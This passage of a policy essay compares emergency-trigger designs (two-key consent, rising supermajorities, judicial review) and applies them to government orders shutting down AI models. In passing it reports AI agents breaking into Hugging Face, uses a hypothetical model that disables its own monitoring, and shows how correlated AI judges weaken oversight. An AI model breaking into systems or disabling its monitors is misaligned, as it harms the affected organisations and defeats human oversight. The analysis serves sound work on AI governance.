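| One body decides | α = 10% | β = 20% | 408 |
| Both must agree | α² = 1% | 1 − (1 − β)² = 36% | 347 |
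| Either is enough | 1 − (1 − α)² = 19% | β² = 4% | 468 |
| Two of three must agree | 3α²(1 − α) + α³ = 2.8% | 3β²(1 − β) + β³ = 10.4% | 157 |

Requiring both bodies to agree cuts false alarms by nine-tenths but nearly doubles the misses. With these costs, it does less harm than a single decider only if fewer than about 12% of alarms are real, and letting either body act does less harm than a single decider only above that share. Requiring two of three bodies to agree reduces both kinds of error compared with a single decider, and it does less harm than requiring both of two bodies unless fewer than about 2% of alarms are real. However, it needs a third competent body, which may be hard to find for AI.

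These figures assume that the two bodies err independently. If the correlation between their false alarms is ρ, the chance that both raise one is α² + ρα(1 − α). With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. That is half the reduction from 10% to 1%, and it makes false alarms more than five times as common as they would be under independence. The same correlation between misses lowers the pair's miss rate from 36% to 28%, because the bodies then tend to miss the same emergencies. At ρ = 1, the pair has the same error rates as a single body.

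The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz formalised this trade-off for organisations that must accept or reject proposals. Li and Hai (2026) tested a version of it in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models that checked facts, solutions to maths problems, computer code and the truth of answers. Setting the number of required votes according to how harmful each kind of error was reduced the total loss by about 13% compared with simple majority voting. Also accounting for shared errors brought the reduction to about 16%. A legislature choosing between one key and two should therefore first decide which kind of error it considers worse.

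The formulas also assume that each body judges as carefully as it would if it were deciding alone. A minister who knows Parliament will check her decision may look less closely at the evidence, and members of Parliament may assume she has already looked. Both error rates would then rise.

### Article 115a of Germany's Basic Law

Germany's constitution requires prior consent for its most serious emergency, the state of defence. This state exists when an armed force attacks the country or is about to. The federal government applies for a determination that it exists. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, makes the determination by two-thirds of the votes cast, which must include a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent.

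The two-thirds requirement matters because the government normally controls a simple majority in the Bundestag. Without it, the chancellor, who gains command of the armed forces once the state of defence takes effect, could rely on supporters' votes alone. A two-thirds majority usually requires votes from the opposition, who don't gain power from a false alarm.

Article 115a also provides a substitute for the Bundestag when immediate action is essential and the Bundestag cannot meet in time or lacks a quorum. A smaller Joint Committee drawn from both chambers then decides, again by a two-thirds majority, so the government does not decide alone.

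If an armed attack has begun and the authorities cannot make the determination at once, the constitution treats them as having made it at the moment the attack began. The federal president announces that time as soon as he can. This rule is close to an automatic indicator, which suits an event that is usually unmistakable. The rule does not apply to a threatened attack, which someone would have to forecast.

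A similar clause for AI would be much harder to apply. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it, so nobody could have announced at the time that an AI emergency had begun. If an official could invoke the clause on her own suspicion, she alone would again be deciding whether an emergency existed.

The Bundestag can end a state of defence at any time with the Bundesrat's consent, and the constitution requires them to end it without delay once the conditions for declaring it no longer exist. Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag while it lasts, which rules out the method Hindenburg used. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so these provisions are untested.

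### South Africa's section 37 and Ackerman's rising majorities

South Africa lets an emergency start without a parliamentary vote but requires one to extend it. Under section 37 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*, a declaration lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs at least 60%, in each case after a public debate.

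The required shares are of all members, so an absence counts against the extension. In a chamber of 400, the government needs 201 votes for the first extension and 240 for later ones. Section 37 also lets any competent court rule on whether the declaration or an extension is valid. A 1997 South African government bill to implement the section also allowed the Assembly to disapprove individual emergency regulations after they were made.

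The deadline is shorter for war. Under section 203 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (Acts Online, 1996), the president alone may declare a state of national defence, but the declaration lapses unless Parliament approves it within seven days. If Parliament is not sitting, the president must summon it within the same period, so he cannot avoid the vote by acting during a recess.

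Ackerman praised section 37 as the first of its kind but wanted to take the idea further. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he expected politicians to respond to each new attack with repressive laws that outlasted the danger. His "supermajoritarian escalator" would work like this:

| Stage | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks at most if the legislature is not sitting | None |
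| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each further two months | 80% |

Ackerman thought repeated votes by a bare majority would make emergency powers seem normal. A governing party could also campaign on the crisis and accuse its opponents of disloyalty. As the share of votes required to extend the emergency rises, smaller and smaller minorities can end it, which gives the president a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who are afraid to vote against an emergency in its first days can withdraw their support later.

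He noticed that this also gives the executive a stronger reason to hide embarrassing facts from the people whose votes it needs. He therefore proposed that opposition members hold a majority on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all documents. To stop a government from letting an emergency expire and declaring another at once, he wanted the share of votes needed to approve a new one to start at the old level and then fall every two months.

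Rising majorities can end emergency powers while a real emergency continues. At 80%, just over a fifth of legislators can block an extension, whatever the facts. Ackerman criticised Poland's limit of one extension for ending emergencies regardless of conditions, and his own proposal carries a milder form of that risk. He accepted it because panic after a terrorist attack usually fades, but a dangerous flaw in an AI model is just as dangerous six months later if nobody has fixed it.

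A legislature facing a lasting AI danger could still pass an ordinary law. That reduces the risk, but it would also let a determined majority make emergency powers permanent without meeting the 80% requirement. The repeated votes matter more than the exact figures, and Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the particular numbers.

Whether a required vote share works as a second key also depends on how the seats are divided among parties. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats in South Africa's 1999 election, so it could have extended an emergency indefinitely by itself. In 2024 it won 159 and would have needed another party's support even for the first extension.

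### Which pairs would catch each other's mistakes on AI

Two bodies can make the same mistake because they want the same result or because they rely on the same evidence. A shared motive raises both error rates. If a minister and her party's legislators each raise false alarms 30% of the time, they will both do so in 9% of cases even if their errors are otherwise independent, which is hardly better than one neutral body. Shared evidence instead makes their errors more correlated, which can happen even when both bodies are honest.

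A minister and a legislature have different motives mainly when different parties control them. The United States will have a Republican president and a Democratic Congress from January 2027, so a rule requiring Congress to ratify an AI shutdown would then give real protection against false alarms. But a hostile majority could also refuse a justified order for partisan reasons. Legislators also learn most of the facts from the executive. Ackerman's opposition-led committee could be adapted to give a few members with security clearance direct access to the test results and technical staff who can interpret them.

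An agency and an outside evaluator are probably the best pair for a dispute like the one over Fable 5. The agency may gain authority from a shutdown, while the evaluator does not and may worry more about losing a developer's cooperation. Their evidence is separate if the evaluator runs its own tests, but not if both only read the same report, as officials and outside specialists did with Amazon's in June.

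A government and the company that runs the model have the most opposed motives, but the company would seldom agree to a shutdown. Suppose the government has the error rates in the table, while the company raises false alarms only 1% of the time and misses half of all real emergencies. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 0.1%, but the pair misses 60% of emergencies. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, so this rule would have prevented the June order whether or not the danger was real.

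The company's knowledge is more useful if either side can stop a model and both must agree to restart it. Companies can already stop their own systems without permission. They can also restart them, as OpenAI did with its hacking tests after a security incident on 5 July, six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside evaluator who had to approve the restart might have asked what the agents had been writing on their message board. But this rule needs a deadline for the evaluator's answer, or a false alarm could keep a model stopped for as long as she hesitated.

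### When both key-holders rely on AI

Officials and evaluators increasingly use AI systems to read logs and summarise test results. If both key-holders rely on the same AI-produced analysis, a single mistake in it can lead both to approve the override.

Voting researchers model this with an outside "opinion leader" who influences each voter. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that influence into ordinary correlation. In a simple version, the AI report and the two key-holders all have the same error rate, and each key-holder adopts the report's conclusion with probability w and otherwise judges independently. The correlation between the key-holders' errors is then w², so the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier calculation would arise if each followed the report about 71% of the time.

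Using a different company's model for the second analysis helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two answers to a prompt was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

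Forecasts may be similarly correlated, which matters for triggers that depend on a future danger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an event nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. That problem doesn't arise when models judge which of two existing answers is better.

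Running one model several times is almost useless as a second opinion. Li and Hai found that repeated runs usually gave nearly identical judgments, and that a majority vote among three runs barely reduced the loss. Using a large panel doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, they would all be wrong about once in 20 million cases, but with a substantial shared influence on their judgments, they were all wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

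Hossain and colleagues found little overlap between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The correlation averaged only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using one as the second key would reduce shared mistakes but add many new ones. A mixed panel of eleven models was right by majority vote in 91.5% of cases, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

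A better safeguard is for one key-holder to work from different evidence, much as ground radar could check a satellite warning in 1983. If the agency relies on an AI summary of a model's behaviour, the evaluator could have people examine the original logs or repeat the decisive test. Hossain and colleagues also recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of cases with known answers. Key-holders could do this with past incidents before an emergency, to estimate ρ instead of guessing it.

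### Absent key-holders and urgent cases

If one body can't be reached, the law must treat its silence as either refusal or consent. Suppose the second body in the earlier example is unavailable 10% of the time. Treating silence as refusal raises the pair's miss rate from 36% to about 42%. Treating it as consent raises the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.9% and lowers the miss rate to about 34%.

Treating silence as consent gives the holder of the override power a reason to act when the second body cannot answer, such as during a recess or late on a Friday. An evaluator serving as the second body could avoid this by naming deputies who are on call at all hours, as Germany's Joint Committee stands in for the Bundestag. A rule requiring two of three bodies to agree can also work when one is absent.

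The best objection to requiring consent beforehand is the delay. Even an available second body takes time to decide, and an AI system attacking a hospital network may do most of its damage in the first hour. Ratification avoids this delay by letting one key-holder act briefly before the second body reviews the decision. With the error rates in the table, one body acting alone would immediately stop 80 of every 100 real emergencies, compared with 64 if both had to agree first. In 100 cases without an emergency, that body would order ten short suspensions, only one of which would continue after the second body's review.

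A law could go further and let either body start a short suspension but require both to continue it. Models would then be suspended immediately in 96 of 100 real emergencies, but also briefly in 19 of 100 cases where there was no emergency. The second decision is the weak point, because if the two bodies judged no better than before, they would wrongly release the model in 32 of those 96 emergencies. They should do better after a day or two of testing, and a developer's temporary fix may make release safe even when the original alarm was right.

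The deadline has to suit the harm. South Africa's 21-day limit would have made no difference in June 2026, because the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. A seven-day limit would have required a second body to approve the order by 19 June, while the facts were still in dispute. A limit of 24 or 48 hours would suit a widely used model better, if an evaluator already knew the system well enough to judge it that quickly.

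Letting one body act before the other agrees also makes sense only if someone can undo the action. A company can switch a suspended model back on, though its customers will have lost some work, but it cannot restore a model after deleting every copy of the weights. An order for permanent deletion should therefore need both bodies' approval beforehand, even if an order for a short suspension does not.

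The holder could defeat any deadline by issuing a new order each time the old one lapsed. Under South Africa's constitution, once a court has released someone held in emergency detention, the state may not detain that person again on the same grounds unless it first shows a court good cause. An AI law could likewise require the second body's agreement for another suspension based on the same evidence. If the official and the company disagreed about whether the evidence was new, a court would probably have to decide.

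## How courts review a declared emergency

When someone challenges an emergency order in court, the judges must decide how much to defer to the view of the facts taken by the official who issued it. The trigger is still self-judging if they accept that view without question, but if they give it no weight, they are the ones deciding whether an emergency exists. Most courts do something in between, and how much they defer often determines the outcome.

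### Five levels of deference

Suppose a minister receives two test reports on an AI model. One finds that the model has disabled its monitoring, and the other finds that the monitoring works. She believes the first and orders a shutdown, and the developer sues.

| Level | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nothing, because her decision is final | The order stands |
| Good faith only | Did she honestly believe the first report? | It stands unless she was lying or had another purpose |
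| Some factual basis | Was there any real evidence for her view? | It stands, because the first report is evidence |
| Reasonableness | Do her reasons and the evidence support the order, given what the law requires? | It depends on why she rejected the second report |
| Fresh judgment | Do the judges themselves think the monitoring was off? | It depends on which report they believe |

The wording of a law suggests which of these levels a court will apply but does not guarantee it. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), Britain's highest court asked only for good faith, although the wartime regulation required "reasonable cause to believe". Lawyers now celebrate Lord Atkin's lone dissent. The law professor Paul Daly writes in *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) that common-law courts have normally shown "reflexive deference" when reviewing emergencies.

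The American precedent for no judicial review is *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had refused to report for duty during the War of 1812, and a court-martial fined him $96. A 1795 law let the president call out the militia if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. Mott argued that nobody had shown such a danger existed. The Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether the danger exists and that his decision binds everyone else. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that soldiers who could dispute an order would obey it too late, and that proving the danger in court might reveal state secrets. He relied on elections and Congress to prevent abuse.

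In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the US Supreme Court accepted a governor's decision to call out troops as conclusive but reviewed what he did with them. Governor Ross Sterling of Texas had declared martial law in four counties and used troops to limit how much oil companies could pump, claiming that their defiance of production limits amounted to insurrection. The Court held that judges decide whether a governor has gone beyond what the disorder requires, and it found no disorder that could justify military control of oil wells. Seven weeks earlier, the Leipzig court had similarly accepted that there was a danger in Prussia but limited what the president could do about it.

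A court can therefore uphold a governor's declaration of emergency but reject the order it was meant to justify. A court following *Sterling* might accept that an AI emergency existed and still strike down an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

### American troops and tariffs

In 2025 President Trump took control of several states' National Guard troops over their governors' objections. The law he used requires one of three triggers: an invasion, a rebellion or the danger of one, or the president's inability "with the regular forces" to execute federal law. His lawyers relied on *Martin v. Mott* to argue that no court could check whether any of these was met.

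The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in June 2025 but asked for very little evidence. Under *Newsom v. Trump*, the president's assessment of the facts and law only had to be plausible and fall within a "range of honest judgment", a phrase from *Sterling*. Protesters in Los Angeles had thrown objects at immigration officers and damaged federal buildings, so the National Guard deployment there probably met that standard.

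A court can find against the president even under this light test. In October Judge Karin Immergut applied it to Portland, Oregon, where protests had become small and mostly calm, and found the president's determination "simply untethered to the facts".

Judge April Perry reached a similar conclusion about Chicago on 9 October, three days after Illinois sued, and blocked the deployment. She saw "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion, according to WTTW's *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump’s National Guard Deployment*, and no evidence that the president was unable to execute the law with regular forces.

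The Supreme Court left her order in force on 23 December by six votes to three, but for a different reason, based on the meaning of "regular forces". The administration thought the term meant civilian law-enforcement officers, so the factual question would have been whether protesters had overwhelmed them. The Court thought the term "likely refers to the regular forces of the United States military", according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Split on Denying Trump Guard Deployment* (2025). On that reading, the president may call up the Guard only when the army may legally execute the law but is unable to. An 1878 statute generally bars the army from police work, and the administration had not identified an exception that applied in Illinois.

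The Court never had to decide how bad the protests were. Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court Upholds Block to Trump’s Chicago Military Takeover* notes that the Court did not address the argument that judges have no power to review deployments at all. The ruling was preliminary, so the Court decided only what the law probably means.

The tariff case followed the same pattern. Trump had declared national emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the justices found no statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

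The justices did not ask whether drugs or trade deficits were an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the government considered the declaration unreviewable, and he repeated Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He used these points to interpret the Act, not to judge the declarations, and only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The ruling left both emergencies in place, and the Act still lets a president block imports completely.

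| Case | Did the judges review whether the emergency existed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Martin v. Mott* (1827) | No | The president's decision is final |
| *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) | Not for calling out troops, but yes for the measures they enforced | The military limits on oil were unlawful |
| *Newsom v. Trump* (2025) | Yes, but lightly | The Los Angeles deployment was probably lawful |
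| *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) | No, although the trial judge had | The law probably did not allow the Chicago deployment |
| *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) | No | The Act does not allow tariffs |

Deciding only what a statute allows has advantages for a court. Judges are experts in reading statutes, need no secret intelligence to do it, and can avoid telling a president that he has misjudged a danger. This approach works well against an official who stretches an old law to cover something new. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order against Anthropic took this approach, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

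It would help much less if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill expressly authorises shutdowns, so a company could seldom argue that the Homeland Security Secretary lacked the power. It would have to argue that no covered incident had occurred or that the order was disproportionate. The Supreme Court's two recent rulings give little guidance on how closely judges would examine whether a covered incident had occurred.

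### Canada: five answers to one question

In Canada, several bodies have applied one statutory trigger to the same three weeks of protest. Under the Emergencies Act of 1988, the cabinet may declare a public order emergency if it believes "on reasonable grounds" that one exists and requires special temporary measures. The definition has two main parts:

- There must be a "threat to the security of Canada", which here meant activities directed towards or supporting serious violence against people or property for a political purpose. Parliament borrowed this definition from the law that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).
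- The situation must be a national emergency, one that seriously endangers Canadians, exceeds what a province can handle and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other law.

Truck drivers and other opponents of Covid-19 rules reached Ottawa on 28 January 2022 and blocked the streets around Parliament. Others blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit. Ottawa's police chief said on 2 February that there might be no "policing solution". On 14 February about 500 vehicles were still in the centre of Ottawa. That day, police at the Coutts crossing in Alberta seized 14 firearms and a large supply of ammunition and arrested eleven people. Prosecutors charged four of them with conspiracy to murder.

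CSIS had concluded that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada as the CSIS Act defines the term. Its director, David Vigneault, nevertheless advised Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to use the Emergencies Act. He later testified that government lawyers had told him the term could have a broader meaning in that Act. The government has never published that legal advice. Unlike CSIS, intelligence officers in Ontario's provincial police had called the convoy a threat to national security on 7 February.

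Trudeau's government declared the emergency on 14 February. It cited the risk of serious violence, but also harm to the economy, trade relations and supplies of essential goods. The emergency measures banned certain gatherings and made banks freeze protesters' accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration a week later by 185 votes to 151. Police cleared Ottawa, and the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

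The Act also requires a public inquiry after every use. Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, led the inquiry and concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the Act's very high standard. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming and accepted that reasonable, well-informed people could disagree with him.

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the decision was unreasonable and that there had been no national emergency. On 16 January 2026, in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association*, three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. Both courts also found that some of the measures violated the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches.

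| Who decided | When | Was the trigger met? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | By 14 February 2022 | No threat to security | The protests did not fit its legal definition |
| Cabinet | 14 February 2022 | Yes | Risk of violence, plus economic harm |
| Rouleau inquiry | February 2023 | Yes | The cabinet had enough credible evidence |
| Federal Court | January 2024 | No | Little violence outside Coutts, and other laws were available |
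| Federal Court of Appeal | January 2026 | No | The same, and the cabinet did not justify its reading of the law |

### Why they disagreed

The largest disagreement was over what counts as serious violence against property. The government argued that a blockade can count, because making a bridge unusable is as dangerous as damaging it. The appeal judges rejected this because it would turn many peaceful blockades of pipelines and railways into grounds for emergency rule, but they accepted that destroying critical infrastructure could qualify. A similar Canadian trigger for AI would need clearer wording, since a cyberattack can shut down a power grid without physically damaging anything.

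The government also argued that the borrowed definition could have a different meaning in the Emergencies Act than in the CSIS law, because the two laws serve different purposes. It never explained how the meanings differed, and the judges could only guess that it wanted a lower threshold. They replied that emergency powers are more intrusive than CSIS's powers, so if anything the threshold should be higher. Mosley had acknowledged that a definition written for a security service may not suit an emergency. He thought the government might have won if Parliament had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined.

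The appeal judges also weighed the evidence differently. Apart from Coutts, they found very little hard evidence of serious violence or threats of it, and they thought the government's explanation relied mostly on economic damage and speculation. They gave CSIS's assessment substantial weight because assessing such threats is the agency's job, though the assessment did not bind the cabinet.

The country's most senior civil servant had asked for an alternative assessment on 14 February, but nobody completed one before the declaration. In her memo recommending the emergency, she told Trudeau that a more detailed assessment was coming separately, but she later testified that no such written document existed. According to Daly, the judges counted the failure to make further inquiries against the government. Daly is not a neutral observer, because he helped lawyers for one of the challengers,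 but the judgment supports his reading. Under the same reasoning, a minister would have good reason to order a second test of an AI model before shutting it down, if there were time.

Finally, the bodies had different jobs. The cabinet had to decide what to do, Rouleau examined the circumstances, and the courts ruled on whether the decision was lawful. Mosley wrote that he had at first leaned towards the government and "may have agreed" to use the Act if he had been at the cabinet table. This need not contradict his ruling. Someone who has to act may sensibly guard against a danger the evidence does not yet establish, but Parliament had authorised emergency powers only when the evidence met a particular standard.

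The government considers Mosley's comment proof that the courts judged with hindsight. It told the Supreme Court of Canada that the courts should have asked whether officials acted reasonably on the information they had. It also said the rulings leave the Act "neutered", in the wording of CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The appeal judges said they had considered only the facts and law before the cabinet at the time. The dates mostly support the judges, because police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge on 13 February and traffic was moving again at two other Ontario crossings by the 14th.

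The government has a better argument about deference. The appeal judges said they were applying reasonableness review, but they largely decided for themselves what "serious violence" means, which is close to deciding the legal question afresh. They justified this partly by the Act's history. Its predecessor, the War Measures Act, made a cabinet proclamation "conclusive evidence" that an emergency existed. The first draft of the new Act let the cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Parliament changed this to "reasonable grounds" in 1988, and the minister responsible said the change would let people challenge a declaration in court.

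The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's challenge to the appeal ruling, according to CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement by the civil-liberties group that won in the lower courts. The court has not yet ruled. Its judgment could restore the declaration, and it will probably settle how closely Canadian judges should review the next one.

### South Korea: what stopped martial law

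President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:23 p.m. on 3 December 2024, claiming that "anti-state forces" were plotting rebellion. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in war or a similar national emergency, when the president needs troops for military purposes or to keep order. Yoon's real conflict was with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and had blocked much of his programme. The martial-law decree banned the Assembly's activities.

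Soldiers landed at the Assembly by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Police blocked the gates, so members, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the walls. Yoon told an army commander to break down the doors and drag the members out before enough of them could gather to vote.

South Korea's National Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law 157 minutes after President Yoon declared it, according to Inquirer's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). Radio Pakistan's *Martial law lifted in South Korea after parliament votes* (2024) reports that 18 of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party. Under Article 77 of the constitution, a president must lift martial law when a majority of all the Assembly's members demands it. Troops began leaving within minutes of the vote, and the cabinet formally ended martial law at about 4:30 a.m.

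No court was involved that night. Article 77 gave the Assembly's vote legal force, but the vote could take place only because people made it physically possible. The Constitutional Court later credited the citizens who resisted at the Assembly and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Yoon was trying to do with troops what Hindenburg had done by dissolving the Reichstag. A South Korean president has no legal power to dissolve the Assembly, so soldiers who obeyed Yoon could not point to an order that looked lawful.

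Another safeguard had already failed. The constitution requires the prime minister and the relevant ministers to sign a declaration of martial law, but Yoon declared it without their signatures. This made the declaration unlawful but did not stop troops from being deployed.

### South Korea: what judged it

The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court then had to decide whether to remove him permanently. It held eleven hearings, examined 16 witnesses and ruled 111 days after the case began (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). On 4 April 2025 all eight sitting justices voted to remove him.

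Yoon argued that declaring martial law is a political decision that judges cannot review, and that martial law had ended too quickly to do any harm. The Court rejected both arguments. It then examined the crisis he claimed to have faced. The Assembly had proposed 22 impeachments of officials, but only two were still being tried when he declared martial law. The laws he objected to had not taken effect, and the 2024 budget was still in force. Even if the Assembly had abused its powers, he could have vetoed bills or gone to court.

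The justices concluded that no crisis existed that could "objectively justify" Yoon's decision to declare martial law, according to The Korea Herald's translation, reprinted in *SPECIAL NOTE*. Yoon had also called martial law a warning to the public about the opposition, but the Court held that the law does not allow it for that purpose. The Court also found serious procedural violations. Yoon briefly told ministers why he was declaring martial law but did not let them discuss it, and he did not notify the Assembly.

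This was close to fresh judgment. The Court went beyond asking whether Yoon sincerely believed in the crisis or had some evidence for it. It compared his claims with the facts and found no emergency.

The ruling came four months after martial law had ended, but it still mattered because a win would have returned Yoon to office as commander-in-chief, and he could have declared martial law again. Criminal courts have since considered the separate question of his personal guilt. A court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In another martial-law case, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July. On 19 November, it overturned the 15-year sentence of Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, and sent the case back, according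 to The Korea Times' *Top court overturns 15-year prison term for ex-PM Han* (2026).

According to *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025), South Korean courts condemned earlier abuses of emergency powers only after the country became a democracy. The justices could judge Yoon safely in 2025 partly because the Assembly had already defeated him. It is much less certain that they could have ruled against him while his troops were still in the streets.

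### Posner and Vermeule's case for deference

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should defer heavily to the executive in an emergency because judges know less than officials about the danger, often cannot see secret evidence and take too long. People could die during the delay, they argue, whereas officials can withdraw a mistaken order. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they add that politics restrains presidents better than law does. A president needs public support and has to look trustworthy, so he may publish evidence or bring in members of the other party even when no court requires it.

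David Dyzenhaus replies in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that review changes how officials behave before any judge rules. An official who expects to defend an order in court has to state her grounds for it, and Parliament, journalists and the people affected can then test them too. This works only if the review is serious. Dyzenhaus warns against "grey holes", in which a court hears the case but demands so little that officials can do almost as they please. He thinks these are worse than no review, because they make unchecked power look lawful.

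South Korea's experience supports Posner and Vermeule's point about speed. The Assembly acted in less than three hours, while the Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule. Canada's courts appear even slower, since the first ruling came 23 months after the emergency had ended. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a court working at either pace would have ruled long after Fable 5 was back online.

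But courts are not always this slow. Three days after Illinois sued, Judge Perry issued a temporary order blocking the Chicago deployment. A statute on AI emergencies could require a first hearing within days, provided the government had to present its evidence there. The judge would have less time to understand the evidence, so a ruling at that stage should be provisional.

Neither country fits the claim about information very well. The Korean justices could see without secret intelligence that the 2024 budget was still in force. The Canadian judges saw much more than they otherwise would have, because the Act required a public inquiry and the judges let the challengers use documents and testimony from it. Without the inquiry, they might never have learned that the promised threat assessment did not exist. The government kept its legal advice secret throughout, so Posner and Vermeule are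 right that officials control much of what a court sees. But that control is at least as strong a reason to require disclosure by law as it is for courts to defer to officials.

Politics backed by a legal rule stopped Yoon. Without Article 77, the 190 members would only have expressed an opinion, and commanders would have found it harder to know whose orders were lawful. The opposition also had a majority. In Canada, by contrast, the governing Liberals and a smaller party that supported them had enough votes to confirm the declaration, and Trudeau had suggested that losing the vote could bring down his government. Polls at the time suggested that most Canadians approved of using the Act.

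That support may mean the declaration was sensible. It also shows that political restraint fails to protect unpopular people like the protesters, because a government risks little by acting against them. An AI company that the public dislikes could be in the same position, even if the evidence against it were weak.

Dyzenhaus's argument works better in Canada than in South Korea. Trudeau's government had to give Parliament a written explanation, which the courts could later compare with the evidence. Parliament, not the judges, imposed that duty, but the explanation would have mattered much less if no court could have acted on it. But the prospect of review did not produce good reasons in February 2022. The main benefit of review may come in the next emergency, when a cabinet will know that it needs a proper threat assessment, though a more cynical cabinet might only improve the wording of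 its explanation.

In Seoul, the prospect of review hardly restrained Yoon. He did not let his own ministers discuss the decision, and he tried to prevent the Assembly from meeting. Review can restrain an official who wants to stay within the law or at least appear to, but its effect on one who is ready to use soldiers depends on whether someone else stops him first.

### How review changes the decision to act

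The earlier decision model supports the Canadian government's warning about hindsight. A court that penalised every false alarm, however good the evidence had been, would have the same effect as blaming a certifier only for false alarms. A neutral official would wait for a probability well above her usual threshold of 0.20 and would miss more real emergencies.

Now suppose the court penalises only orders that the evidence did not support when the official made them, meaning those below 0.20. A neutral official never issues such orders, so her threshold stays the same. An official who gains 15 by declaring an emergency would otherwise act at 0.08, but a penalty of 15 on unsupported orders cancels that gain and raises her threshold to 0.20. Review based on the evidence at the time can therefore correct a biased official without making a neutral one too cautious.

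Effective review of a declared emergency depends on judges being able to tell weak evidence from strong. If they sometimes annulled well-supported orders, even a fair official would become more cautious about issuing them. The risk is higher with AI because the evidence may be test results that few judges can interpret and experts disagree about. A court could appoint its own technical expert, but the expert would need access to the model and enough time to repeat the decisive test.

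Judicial review also does little when officials fail to recognize an emergency. Courts usually hear from people harmed by an order, and when an official does nothing, there is no order to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Congress can allow review under a particular law by specifying when the agency must act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act as drafted, a hospital that feared a rogue AI system probably could not make the Secretary shut it down.

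## Courts and government orders against AI developers

Two American courts ruled in 2026 on whether the government could treat an AI developer as a danger to national security. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might let someone disrupt or spy on military systems. A California judge found one version of the designation unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. The designation keeps a model out of military work but doesn't switch it off for anyone else, so it is not an override power. But the official who used it also decided whether the risk existed, and the judges had to decide how far to trust his view.

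### From a contract dispute to a security risk

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. In making these threats, Hegseth treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

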